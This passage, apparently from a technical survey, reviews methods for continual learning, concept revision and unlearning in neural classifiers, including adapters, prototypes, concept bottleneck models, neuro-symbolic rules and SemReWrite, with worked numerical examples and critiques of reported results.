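In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, summarizes Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The founders want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a stake in this being true.

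The CIFAR-100 test offers little support for the claim, because the network could train on every old category throughout. The test is relevant to whether a network can keep learning, and Sutton was more cautious about that problem in Amii's account of the paper. He thought continual backpropagation at least showed that the problem could be solved, but that other researchers might find better solutions. To support the stronger claim, someone would have to withhold the old data and show that accuracy on the old categories stays high.

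The ideas behind the algorithm may have wider uses, since a system that can estimate how useful its parts are could protect the useful ones as well as reset the rest. It would then resemble EWC, and it would need an estimate of usefulness that does not collapse when a category is absent for a while. Learning rates for individual weights might help, but a weight with a low learning rate still drifts if the new data keep pushing it in one direction.

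Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* takes nearly the opposite view, that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the small networks of 35 years ago. This is too pessimistic about neural networks in general, since replay prevents much of the loss when old examples are available. But no one has yet shown that a network can avoid forgetting without either old data or a label identifying the current task.

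Preventing all forgetting would still not determine which answers a network should give up. Resetting unused units might help with a withdrawn category, because the units that served only that category would gradually fall out of use and be reset. If the owners later restored the category, the network would have to learn it again.

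## Giving concepts separate parameters or explicit representations

Learning a new concept can interfere with an old one only through the features or weights they share. In the feature-overlap formula of Ramasesh and colleagues, training on a new example leaves the network's output for an old one unchanged if the two inputs have no features in common. Designers can therefore reduce forgetting by giving each new concept some weights of its own.

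Take the two-weight network at (1, −1), where it answers 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). Freezing w₁ protects the first answer, but it also blocks a revision of that answer from 1 to 0. Adding a weight v on the same input gives

output = (w₁ + v)x₁ + w₂x₂

Separate weights make a change easy to undo, but they don't limit it to the right inputs. With v = −1, for example, the output for (1, 0) is 0, and deleting v restores the old answer exactly. But v also changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to −1.

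### A new adapter for each stage

An adapter is a small trainable network inserted into a large pretrained one. Each stage adds one adapter, while the large network and the earlier adapters stay frozen. At test time, the system has to infer which adapter to use because the images don't come with stage labels.

*Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) treats this choice as the main difficulty. Its method runs the image through every adapter and picks the one with the most confident prediction, as measured by the lowest entropy:

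entropy = −sum over labels of P(label) × ln P(label)

The method picks an adapter that gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 over one that gives them 0.6 and 0.4, because the first prediction has lower entropy (0.33 compared with 0.67).

Choosing the wrong adapter matters less if the system also uses knowledge common to all stages. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a version that merges all the adapters into a universal one, giving each weight the sign most adapters share and the largest magnitude. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 become 0.5. The final prediction combines the scores of the chosen adapter and the universal one. *Miles* (2026) avoids choosing an adapter in advance. It adds an adapter and a small sub-network per stage, runs all of them on every image, and picks the class whose stored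 average is nearest. Each stage therefore adds computation to every later prediction.

Confidence is an unreliable way to choose an adapter after a concept has been revised. Suppose the road camera's first adapter calls a pickup a "vehicle" with a probability of 0.99, and a later one calls it a "truck" with a probability of 0.9. The entropies are 0.06 and 0.33, so the system picks the outdated adapter. Switching that adapter off would solve the problem for pickups, but the same adapter may also recognize pedestrians, so the owners would have to record which of its labels are still valid. In SemReWrite, by Lamaakal and colleagues, the input instead determines how strongly an added module acts.

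### Prompts and prototypes

Here, a prompt is a set of learned numbers fed into a frozen network along with its normal input. *ProTPS* (2026) builds on CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and text in the same feature space. ProTPS learns a text prompt for each class, and when new classes arrive, it freezes the old prompts and adds new ones.

*Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that even with the large network frozen, forgetting can happen inside the prompts if stages share them. It recommends avoiding this with prototypes, which require no training on the stream. A prototype is the average of a class's features under the frozen network, and a new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. This is the simple rule that beat most continual-learning methods on CIFAR-100.

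Here is the road camera's history with two invented features. The prototype for "pedestrian" is always (1, 2). The training images for "vehicle" are two cars at (6, 1) and (6, 3) and two lorries at (10, 1) and (10, 3). The average of all four is (8, 2).

| Step | Other prototypes | Hatchback at (6, 1) | Pickup at (7.5, 2) | Motorcycle at (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vehicle (8, 2) | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle |
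| Add "bicycle" | vehicle (8, 2), bicycle (3, 6) | vehicle | vehicle | bicycle |
| Split "vehicle" | car (6, 2), truck (10, 2), bicycle (3, 6) | car | car | bicycle |
| Correct pickups | car (6, 2), truck (8.75, 2), bicycle (3, 6) | car | truck | bicycle |
| Restore "vehicle" | vehicle (8, 2), bicycle (3, 6) | vehicle | vehicle | bicycle |

Reinstating the saved "vehicle" prototype restores every answer from before the split, with no training and no images. One of those answers is wrong. The system classifies the motorcycle as a bicycle because it is 4.2 from "vehicle" and only 2.2 from "bicycle". The motorcycle had been classified correctly until the "bicycle" class was added, and the error appeared even though no old prototype had moved and the system had lost nothing.

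The split needs labelled images, because the average (8, 2) alone is not enough to tell that it came from two groups. The correction also needs them. Adding two pickups at (7.5, 2) to the truck average moves it from (10, 2) to (8.75, 2), which puts pickups nearer to "truck" (1.25) than to "car" (1.5). But a large estate car at (7.6, 2), previously classified correctly, is now classified as a truck. A separate pickup prototype labelled "truck" would cause the same error, because the frozen features of the estate car and the pickups are almost identical.

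*Read Between the Layers* (2023) explains that plain distance also wrongly treats the features of pretrained networks as uncorrelated. *RanPAC* (2023) describes methods that correct for this by updating a covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary together, as data arrive. This matrix affects the boundaries between all classes, so restoring an old classifier exactly would require saving the matrix as well as the prototypes.

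### A frozen model with a growing memory

A single average describes a class only crudely when its members look very different. The model in *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (October 2026) stores individual examples instead. It combines an encoder, which turns images into features, with TabPFN, a pretrained classifier that takes labelled examples as part of its input. The researchers first trained the encoder on handwritten letters labelled with seven kinds of stroke, such as curves and loops. They then froze the whole model and introduced digits in stages, two at a time, adding five images of each digit to its memory. The model uses the entire memory to classify every test image, so it never has to choose which stage an image belongs to.

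On Split MNIST, the frozen model reached an average accuracy of 79.4%, against 74.9% for DER++ and 63.8% for TabPFN with ordinary pretrained image features. L2P, in which stages share a pool of prompts, reached 47.1% and lost 42 percentage points to forgetting. InfLoRA, which trains restricted low-rank updates, forgot slightly less than the frozen model in the paper's results (5.8 points against 7.2), although the paper states that its model forgot least in every setting. On rotated digits, where the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes, the frozen model reached 78.9% and InfLoRA 95.8%.

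Something similar to the motorcycle example happened in the worst of five runs, where accuracy on 2s and 3s fell from 80% to 56% when 6s and 7s entered the memory. Of the 108 images that the model newly misclassified, 92 were 2s that it now called 7s, although its readings of their strokes had hardly changed. Many of these 2s had the strokes of a letter z, and so did three of the five stored 7s. Of the 2s that the model had previously classified correctly, it now misclassified 72% of those that looked like a z and 25% of the others.

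Revision would be simple in such a system because the owners could relabel the stored examples, and the next prediction would use the new labels. The paper does not test this. Its stroke readings help explain errors, but users can't yet correct an answer by changing a reading.

### Cobweb/4V: learning by counting

Cobweb/4V also stores averages, but it organizes them in a tree. Each node holds the number of images it has received, the mean and spread of their pixels, and a table of their labels. A new image travels down from the root and updates the nodes along its path. At each branch, the program can add the image to a child node, create a new child, merge two children or split one. To predict a label, the program combines the label tables of several well-matching nodes instead of choosing a module.

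In *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025) tested three explanations for why this program forgets so little. They trained it on digits, clothing, photographs and medical scans in ten batches each, with one class appearing only in the first two.

| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganizing the tree protects old knowledge | Cobweb/4V with and without merging and splitting | A fixed tree was less accurate, but still forgot only gradually |
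| Updating few nodes reduces interference | CobwebNN, a neural version, updating one path or many | No substantial difference |
| Counting beats gradient steps | Fixed Cobweb/4V against one-path CobwebNN | CobwebNN's accuracy on the chosen class fell sharply, Cobweb/4V's stayed stable |

The third hypothesis had the strongest support. The paper's abstract still credits sparse updates with reducing interference, although the experiment on them was inconclusive. The third test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the update rule, because CobwebNN also differs from Cobweb/4V in other ways, such as fixing the spread of every node instead of learning it.

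The arithmetic behind the third hypothesis is simple. After N examples, Cobweb/4V updates a mean by

new mean = old mean + (new value − old mean) / (N + 1)

If 99 examples have the value 0 and the next 20 have the value 1, the mean rises from 0 to 20/119, or about 0.17. An estimate updated by gradient-style steps with a fixed rate of 0.1 would rise to 0.88, nearly erasing the effect of the first 99 examples.

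Storing label counts in each node protects old knowledge well, but it slows revision when the old labels no longer apply. If a node's label table contains 99 pickups labelled "car", it takes 100 labelled "truck" to change the majority. To change it sooner, someone would have to correct the old counts. The tree's merging and splitting does not correct them, because it regroups similar images without changing their recorded labels.

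### Predicting named concepts before the final label

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "has fur" or "has a cargo bed", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. With a suitable list of concepts, a revision can be tiny. Suppose the road camera calls an engine-powered vehicle a truck when this score is positive:

truck score = (has a cargo bed) + (is heavy) − 1.5

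A pickup has a bed but is not heavy, so it scores −0.5 and counts as a car. Changing 1.5 to 0.5 raises its score to 0.5 and makes it a truck. A hatchback still scores below zero and a lorry still scores above it, and the part of the network that processes images has not changed. But if "has a cargo bed" is not on the list, no change to the final step can separate pickups from cars.

*Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defined a task in which the number of named concepts grows along with the number of classes. It used CUB-200 and Animals with Attributes (AwA), which has 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. The first phase introduces half of the classes and half of the concepts, and up to eight more phases add the rest. Classes never reappear in later phases, and their definitions stay the same.

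Their method, CONCIL, freezes the image network after the first phase. The concept layer and the class layer then gain new outputs in each phase, and the model always considers every concept and class so far, with no selection step. Both layers use linear regression, which has an exact solution. For one weight w, with inputs z and targets c, it is

w = (sum of z × c) / (sum of z² + λ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the weight from growing too large. New data only add to the two sums, so the method can discard the images and still find the same weight as if it had kept them.

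| Accuracy after nine phases | CUB concepts | CUB classes | AwA concepts | AwA classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 65.0% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 17.9% |
| CONCIL | 82.0% | 60.4% | 97.0% | 85.5% |

The baseline had no protection against forgetting, so a comparison with replay would have been more informative. CONCIL lost about 10 percentage points on old CUB classes and 8 on AwA, although Lai and colleagues credit it with "absolute knowledge memory". One likely reason is that the class layer learns from predicted concepts, which change when the concept layer updates. The sums also treat a missing concept label as a zero, so if "striped" is added in the second phase, every tiger from the first phase counts as not striped.

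Exact memory is also a problem for revision. If the input z = 1 first had the target 1 and now has the target 0, the sums give w = ½ (ignoring λ), the same compromise as training on both labels. The owners would have to know the old example's contribution and subtract it.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, do make this subtraction, using the original training data. They distinguish it from the usual way of correcting such models, in which a doctor, say, overwrites one wrong concept and gets a better diagnosis for one patient. That leaves the model free to make the same error on the next patient. Their method estimates what retraining with corrected concept labels would have produced:

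new weights = old weights − (gradient with corrected labels − gradient with old labels) / curvature

Suppose one weight is fitted to four examples labelled 1, using half the squared error as the loss. The curvature is 4. Correcting one label to 0 changes the gradient by 1, so the weight moves by 1/4, from 1 to 0.75, which is the new average of the four labels. Correcting all four moves it to 0. The formula is exact here but only approximate for a deep network. After updating the concept predictor, the method also updates the final step, because its inputs have changed.

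### Right answers from wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic systems, like the one in the penguin experiment, combine neural networks with explicit rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) used DeepProbLog, in which people supply the rules. In one task, the system sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The rule for addition is fixed, so training cannot overwrite it.

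On a nine-stage sequence of sums, the replay method DER reached 68% accuracy with DeepProbLog, which is given the rules of addition, and 19% with a concept bottleneck model, which had to learn them from examples. The bottleneck model scored lower even though it had concept labels for 10% of the images and DeepProbLog had none.

But a network can get the sums right while misclassifying the digits. In another task, the first stage contains only 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A network could classify 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 both as 5, and 8 as 7. The sums would then be 1 + 5, 5 + 5, 3 + 7 and 5 + 7, which give the correct totals. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. Without any concept labels, accuracy on new combinations of digits was only about 10%.

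Changing the rule from addition to multiplication would expose such a shortcut, because the system would answer 25 for 4 × 6. The rule is easy to edit, but the edit works only if the concepts it relies on mean what the editor thinks they mean.

A few labelled examples can show which of the possible readings of the concepts is right. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image of each digit is enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use the same idea in *Right for the Right Reasons*, comparing inputs with a handful of labelled examples. Labels are less decisive when a model also has to learn its rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns that such a model can recognize the concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rules.

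When training proceeds in stages, the system must also preserve the correct interpretation of its concepts. Marconato and colleagues' method, COOL, stores the network's concept probabilities with each replayed example and penalizes departures from them. Concept labels for 1% of the training data were enough, or about 30 examples per stage on the digit task. DER does not replay concepts, and concepts it learned correctly in one stage became corrupted in the next. COOL's concept accuracy was about 30 points higher than DER's on the digit task and 60 points higher on a task with coloured shapes.

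COOL assumes that rules may change but concepts keep their meanings. It would suit merging "child" and "police officer" into "special subject", which only needs a new rule. If the meaning of "child" changed, COOL would keep training the network toward its old meaning.

### Repairing a faulty set of rules

The rules themselves may be incomplete. Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026), in *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention*, give the example of finding photographs of birds or fish taken by Alice or Bob, where Alice's animals must not be able to fly. An expert writes

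(Alice or Bob) and (hollow bones or gills)

The rule misses penguins, whose bones are not hollow, and ignores the condition about flying. The available labels cover only the photographer, bones and gills, so they are not enough to repair the rule fully. The NeTheR method can add a neural concept that learns from the pictures, such as a detector that comes to respond to wings.

For each place in the rule, NeTheR finds the influence set, the examples whose answer could change if that part became true or false. The affected region, by contrast, includes only the examples whose answer should change. NeTheR then calculates how good the revised rule would be if a new neural concept got the whole influence set right, and if it got the whole set wrong. In one worked example, the current rule has an F1-score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.55. A neural concept could bring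 it to anything between 0.50 and 0.86, while adding a condition on an existing label would give a certain 0.77. If the best and worst cases are equally likely, the neural concept's expected score is 0.68, so NeTheR adds the condition instead. If earlier neural concepts had come 80% of the way from their worst case to their best, the expected score would be 0.79 and NeTheR would choose the neural concept.

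It then trains only the new concept and freezes the earlier ones. Training the new and earlier concepts together took longer and was no more accurate. At test time the rule combines all its parts, so there is no module to select.

Bocklandt and colleagues created 216 faulty rules for nine datasets by removing conditions from correct rules. Revising them with NeTheR raised the average F1-score on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.15. When NeTheR started from learned decision trees instead, it made the rules worse on all three datasets without images. Across both experiments, neural concepts on non-image data raised the score by 0.14 on the data used to choose revisions but lowered it by 0.07 on new data. Only the image networks were pretrained, which probably explains much of the difference between the image and non-image results.

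In these experiments, NeTheR revises a wrong rule towards a correct one that stays fixed, so they do not test what happens when the correct rule changes. Its edits should still be easy to undo, because removing an added concept leaves the older ones unchanged. The edits are harder to understand, because the concepts it invents have no names. An editor who wants to change the rule about wings would first have to find out which concept detects wings.

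### The cost of sharing a frozen network

Separate parts can take up a lot of memory. CONCIL stores no old images, but each of its two layers uses 25,000 expanded features and needs a matrix of how they vary together. Each matrix has 625 million numbers and takes up about 2.5 gigabytes at standard precision, far more than the image network itself. Prototypes are much smaller, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers per class, so keeping every past version would take little memory.

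The shared features are a more serious constraint. In the LECO wildlife test, a network learned the new species much less well when its features stayed frozen. Strong pretrained features make this problem less likely, but they may not capture every future distinction. If the owners retrain the shared network, the saved prototypes no longer match its features, and the adapters receive inputs they were not trained on. Restoring the old "vehicle" prototype would then give unpredictable answers, unless the owners had also kept the old network or could recompute the prototype from old images.

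## Rewriting one concept and leaving the rest alone

SemReWrite, by Lamaakal and colleagues, also adds a small module to a frozen pretrained network. For each image, it estimates the probability that a revision changes the correct answer, and it adjusts the image's features more when that probability is high. The pretrained network is usually CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with the features of each category's written definition.

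### How SemReWrite decides what to change

The method first uses CLIP to turn the old and new definitions of a concept into lists of numbers, then subtracts the old list from the new one. The difference describes how the concept's meaning has changed, but not which images the change affects.

To find those images, the method classifies each image twice, once with the old definitions and once with the new ones. If p stands for the old probabilities, q for the new ones and m for their average, it calculates

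discrepancy = [sum of p × ln(p/m) + sum of q × ln(q/m)] / (2 ln 2)

The discrepancy is 0 when the old and new definitions give an example the same probabilities, and 1 when the two sets of probabilities do not overlap at all. Suppose a pickup has probabilities of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "truck" under the old definitions, and 0.2 and 0.8 under the new ones. Its discrepancy is 0.40. A hatchback that goes from 0.97 and 0.03 to 0.93 and 0.07 has a discrepancy of only 0.01.

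New definitions can shift the probabilities of images whose label should stay the same. The method therefore adds a second estimate from a small network, the localizer, which learns from the newly labelled examples. The average of the two estimates is the gate:

a = ½ × discrepancy + ½ × localizer's estimate

If the localizer gives the pickup 0.9 and the hatchback 0.1, their gates are 0.65 and about 0.05.

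The third step changes the features:

new features = old features + a × (M × old features)

M is a low-rank matrix that reduces the 512 features to eight numbers, then expands them back to 512. It needs 8,192 weights, compared with 262,144 for an unrestricted matrix. The pickup gets 65% of the full change and the hatchback gets 5%.

The new definitions apply to all images, so the model's answer for a hatchback image can change even if the image's gate is zero. When Lamaakal and colleagues replaced the definitions without any training, preservation accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.5%.

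### The loss terms

Training handles the last two steps, preserving valid answers and suppressing outdated ones. The loss is

loss = L_new + L_pres + 0.5 L_erase + 0.1 L_sem + 0.5 L_gate + 0.0001 L_reg

| Term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| L_new | A low probability for the new label: −ln P(new label), averaged over the labelled examples |
| L_pres | Differences between the old and current probabilities of unchanged concepts, on unlabelled images weighted by 1 − a |
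| L_erase | A high probability for the outdated answer: −ln(1 − P(old answer)), on labelled examples weighted by a |
| L_sem | Concepts that drift from their written definitions or from related concepts |
| L_gate | Errors in the localizer's estimates for the labelled examples |
| L_reg | Large weights in the added module and large adjustments to the concepts |

L_pres resembles the output penalty in LwF, but it excludes the probabilities of redefined concepts, so it does not penalize changes in a pickup's probability for "car". It also gives less weight to images that the revision probably affects.

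L_erase applies only when the old answer is now wrong but its label still exists. Suppose the label for a pickup changes from "car" to "truck", and two networks both give "truck" a probability of 0.4. The first gives "car" 0.5 and "bicycle" 0.1, while the second gives "car" 0.1 and "bicycle" 0.5. L_new is 0.92 for both, but L_erase is 0.69 for the first and 0.11 for the second. With only two labels, 1 − P(car) equals P(truck), so L_erase penalizes the same thing as L_new.

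The bird revision in EvoShift-Bench shows a gap in this design. Class A gains birds with a striped breast and class B loses them. Both concepts change, so the method omits L_pres. By the paper's formula, the localizer's target is also 1 for every labelled bird, so it has no examples of birds whose answers should stay the same. SemReWrite still scored about 90 on boundary revisions, and it is unclear what kept the other birds' answers from changing.

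### Two ways to score 82

Lamaakal and colleagues compared the methods using four newly labelled examples per changed concept. Full fine-tuning updates all the network's weights, while LoRA trains low-rank additions to the frozen weights and applies them equally to every image. The replay memory held only examples whose labels were still valid, so this test does not measure the possible damage from replaying expired labels.

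| Method | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention | Combined score (SRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 51.6% | 94.2% | 41.8% | 66.7 |
| New definitions, no training | 65.8% | 92.5% | 29.7% | 76.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.7% | 80.1% | 13.6% | 82.3 |
| LoRA | 83.6% | 84.9% | 14.8% | 84.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 73.8% | 92.4% | 27.1% | 82.1 |
| LwF | 76.2% | 92.1% | 24.6% | 83.4 |
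| Replay | 78.4% | 91.0% | 21.9% | 84.2 |
| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% | 91.1 |

Fine-tuning and EWC have almost the same combined score. Fine-tuning learned most of the new answers but lost 14 percentage points on images whose answers should have stayed the same. EWC lost less than two points on those images but kept twice as much of the outdated knowledge.

The combined score does not account for how many images the revision affects. If it affects 10% of them, these figures give an overall accuracy of 80.6% for fine-tuning and 90.5% for EWC. Fine-tuning has the higher overall accuracy only when the revision affects more than about 53% of images.

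EWC with a penalty of zero is ordinary fine-tuning, so the two rows probably differ only in the strength of the penalty. A strength between the two might score better than either, but Lamaakal and colleagues do not report the strength they used. SemReWrite can avoid much of this trade-off because it changes some inputs' features more than others'.

The unchanged model's 51.6% accuracy on the affected images is hard to explain, because a model that had learned the old rule well should get almost all of them wrong. EWC's rewrite accuracy and obsolete retention add up to 100.9%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same predictions, so obsolete retention here is probably the average probability of the outdated label.

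The paper's overall accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with its other results. Overall accuracy should lie between rewrite and preservation accuracy, but SemReWrite's is 87.9%, below both. Fine-tuning's figures imply that the revisions affected about 24% of the images, and LwF's imply 87%, although the averages cover the same five kinds of revision. The near-tie between 82.3 and 82.1 could therefore be an accident of measurement. The differences of 11 and 12 points in rewrite and preservation accuracy are better evidence, and they fit what one would expect from the loss functions.

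### More labels make fine-tuning more destructive

Extra labels helped fine-tuning learn the revision but damaged its other answers.

| New labels per changed concept | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: rewrite accuracy | 74.2% | 80.5% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning: preservation accuracy | 84.8% | 82.8% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| Fine-tuning: combined score | 79.1 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
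| SemReWrite: rewrite accuracy | 79.2% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| SemReWrite: preservation accuracy | 94.0% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| SemReWrite: combined score | 86.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 92.7 |

All the new labels concern changed concepts, so fine-tuning has no penalty for damaging the unchanged ones. The number of passes was fixed at 20, so more labels may also have meant more updates.

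Extra labels also improve SemReWrite's gate. In random pairs of one affected and one unaffected image, the affected image had the higher gate value 82% of the time with one label per concept and 94% of the time with 16.

### Which parts of SemReWrite matter

Lamaakal and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, again with four labels per concept.

| Version | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention | Combined score |
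|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% | 91.1 |
| No localization | 87.7% | 82.2% | 10.8% | 84.9 |
| No preservation term | 90.2% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 84.2 |
| No erasure term | 84.5% | 93.2% | 18.9% | 88.6 |
| No graph of related concepts | 86.1% | 92.0% | 10.7% | 89.0 |
| No comparison of old and new definitions | 83.2% | 91.8% | 14.9% | 87.3 |
| Updates to the whole network | 89.4% | 84.1% | 8.2% | 86.6 |

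Removing localization barely affected how well the method learned the new answers, but preservation accuracy fell by 11 points even with the preservation term still in place.

In a version with localization but no erasure term, adding the preservation term raised preservation accuracy from 82.0% to 93.2%, but it also raised obsolete retention from 14.3% to 18.9%. The preservation term therefore protected some outdated answers, even though it was designed to ignore redefined concepts. Adding the erasure term then reduced obsolete retention to 7.9%, with almost no change in preservation accuracy.

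### Successive revisions and returns

In another test, the same model went through five revisions without a reset. Between the first and the fifth, SemReWrite's rewrite accuracy fell from 89.2% to 86.9% and its preservation accuracy from 93.5% to 92.4%. Obsolete retention also fell, from 9.8% to 8.1%, so the extra errors on affected images probably didn't come from the model returning to the outdated answer.

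Over 20 revisions, SemReWrite's combined score fell steadily from 91.2 to 87.4. The scores of LoRA and LwF fell from about 84 to 77.6, a loss about 1.7 times as large.

SemReWrite also recovered best when an earlier definition returned.

| Method | Accuracy when the definition first applied | Accuracy after its return | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.9% | 75.5% | 12.4 points |
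| LwF | 84.8% | 81.9% | 2.9 points |
| Replay | 85.9% | 83.1% | 2.8 points |
| SemReWrite | 89.0% | 87.8% | 1.2 points |

Lamaakal and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's 12-point gap to interference from the intermediate definition. But accuracy here covers all the images, and fine-tuning damages answers that should have stayed the same at every revision, so much of the gap could be accumulated damage rather than difficulty in recovering the old definition. Reporting rewrite and preservation accuracy separately after the return to the old definition would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

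SemReWrite's gap may be avoidable. Its pretrained network never changes, so an owner could save the small trained parts and reload them later, much like the saved "vehicle" prototype. Reloading them would also discard anything the model had learned since the save, such as a new category for bicycles.

### The conditions behind these results

SemReWrite starts from a network with strong pretrained features. Its combined score was 91.1 with CLIP, 89.9 with the similar model SigLIP, and 88.7 with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. These results don't show that the method would work on a small classifier trained from scratch.

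The method also needs an announcement that explains the change clearly. Rewording the definitions lowered the combined score by less than a point, but removing important details lowered it to 82.4. Wrong labels did less harm than missing details. With 30% of the new labels wrong, SemReWrite still scored 85.9, compared with 76.9 for LoRA. Performance was much worse when the definitions changed and the images also became sketches or clip art, or were corrupted or poorly lit, with an average score of 76.3.

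SemReWrite's lead over LoRA grew from 5.8 points when a revision affected 10% of images to 9.5 points when it affected 60%. Lamaakal and colleagues write that the advantage narrows as revisions become broader, which contradicts their measurements within the range they tested. Selective rewriting should still matter less when a revision affects nearly everything, because there is little left to preserve.

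The same researchers built SemReWrite and the benchmark, and SemReWrite uses both the written definitions and the unlabelled pool that the benchmark provides. All the trained methods received the same labelled examples, but the paper does not specify whether the standard methods also received the definitions and the pool. SemReWrite's lead could therefore come partly from extra information. This matters less for the contrast between fine-tuning and EWC, since neither method normally uses definitions or unlabelled data.

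### Independent evidence on correcting classifiers

Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on a few corrections damages other answers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) corrected a network that misclassified vehicles with wooden wheels. Fine-tuning fixed errors on the class used for the correction, but on other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed. Editing the network's rule for wooden wheels also reduced errors on other vehicles.

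Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, corrected one misclassified image at a time, for example a volleyball that the network had called a basketball. Nearly every method could fix the single image, but it was much harder to also fix similar images without changing the answers for unrelated ones. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to select which weights to edit, and this gave the best trade-off. When very few weights were edited, it did significantly better than editing the same number of randomly chosen weights, so the choice of weights mattered as well as their number.

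This supports selective updating, although SemReWrite selects inputs and Yang and colleagues select weights. In Yang and colleagues' tests, LoRA left unrelated answers unchanged but generalized poorly, whereas in EvoShift-Bench it learned the revision well but did more damage. Neither of these editing studies changes the correct answer, since the correct label for a volleyball was "volleyball" both before and after the edit.

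There is mixed evidence on whether EWC resists revision. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports that strong EWC nearly froze a network's internal representations and limited later learning, with LwF in between. But Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, found that EWC could erase old answers almost completely. They removed classes from a pretrained classifier by training it to do badly on them, while replaying some examples of the remaining classes. The loss on the removed classes was

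L_forget = max(0, B − ordinary classification loss)

This raises the classification loss until it reaches the bound B. The table shows the results of removing 20 of 100 photograph categories, and then another 20.

| Method | Accuracy on the removed 20 | Accuracy on the remaining 80 | Accuracy on the first 20 after the second removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 87.4% | 89.9% | – |
| EWC | 0.1% | 78.6% | 0.2% |
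| LwF | 0.9% | 85.2% | 2.4% |
| DER++ | 9.4% | 89.7% | 50.1% |
| GS-LoRA++ | 0.1% | 86.0% | 0.3% |

Here EWC erased the old answers and damaged the others, the reverse of its behaviour in EvoShift-Bench. Whether EWC keeps outdated answers therefore depends on how strongly the new loss pushes against the penalty, as in the one-weight example. L_forget pushes directly against the old answer, while the standard methods in EvoShift-Bench had only a few new labels to learn from.

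The amount of data can also matter. When Zhao and colleagues used EWC and only four images per person to remove ten people from a face classifier, the classifier still recognized them 18.2% of the time, down from 72.7%. With more images, it never recognized them. But in another test, four images per person were enough to remove 20 people completely.

With DER++, the first 20 categories seemed mostly forgotten, but accuracy on them rebounded to 50.1% while the network was learning to forget the next 20. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a shortcut for suppressing the first 20, which later training undid. A concept revision could be reversed in the same way, and testers would detect this only by rechecking earlier revisions after each new one.

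GS-LoRA++ limits the loss of accuracy on the remaining classes by changing less of the network. It adds low-rank modules to every block of layers, with a penalty that sets entire modules to zero unless they are useful. The benefit was greatest for classes with no replay images. In its developers' face-recognition test, which included five such people, accuracy on those five fell from 70.9% to 26.0% with EWC after the first removal, but only to 60.9% with GS-LoRA++. After four removals, it was 0% with EWC and 23.9% with GS-LoRA++. SemReWrite's preservation term could also fail to protect a concept if its unlabelled pool contains no images of that concept.

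Revising a concept requires teaching the new answer as well as removing the old one. *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022) tested a digit classifier trained on mislabelled sevens. Retraining without those examples made its answers for such sevens unpredictable, so fixing them also required the correct labels. This supports SemReWrite's combination of learning the new answer and suppressing the old one.

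A network can also stop giving an answer while keeping the features behind it. Zhao and colleagues compared GS-LoRA++ with blocking the output weights of the removed people, then retrained only the output layer on everyone. Accuracy on the removed people recovered to about 70% after blocking, but only to about 17% after GS-LoRA++. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) likewise recovered supposedly unlearned classes from several networks without real images.

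Blocking the output is therefore not enough for a privacy request, but it may be the better choice for a shop that drops its "DVD" category. In *OSR*, Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that removes a label by redistributing its probability among the other labels, without retraining or access to the original data. The shop can switch the filter off if the category returns.

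## Updating knowledge in the weights of language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It has no separate output for each fact that an owner could switch off, as the shop could with its "DVD" label. The weights that produce "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" also handle grammar, arithmetic and many other facts. Pretraining on a huge collection of text sets these weights. Owners who want to change them later usually train the model further, which can damage anything else the weights support.

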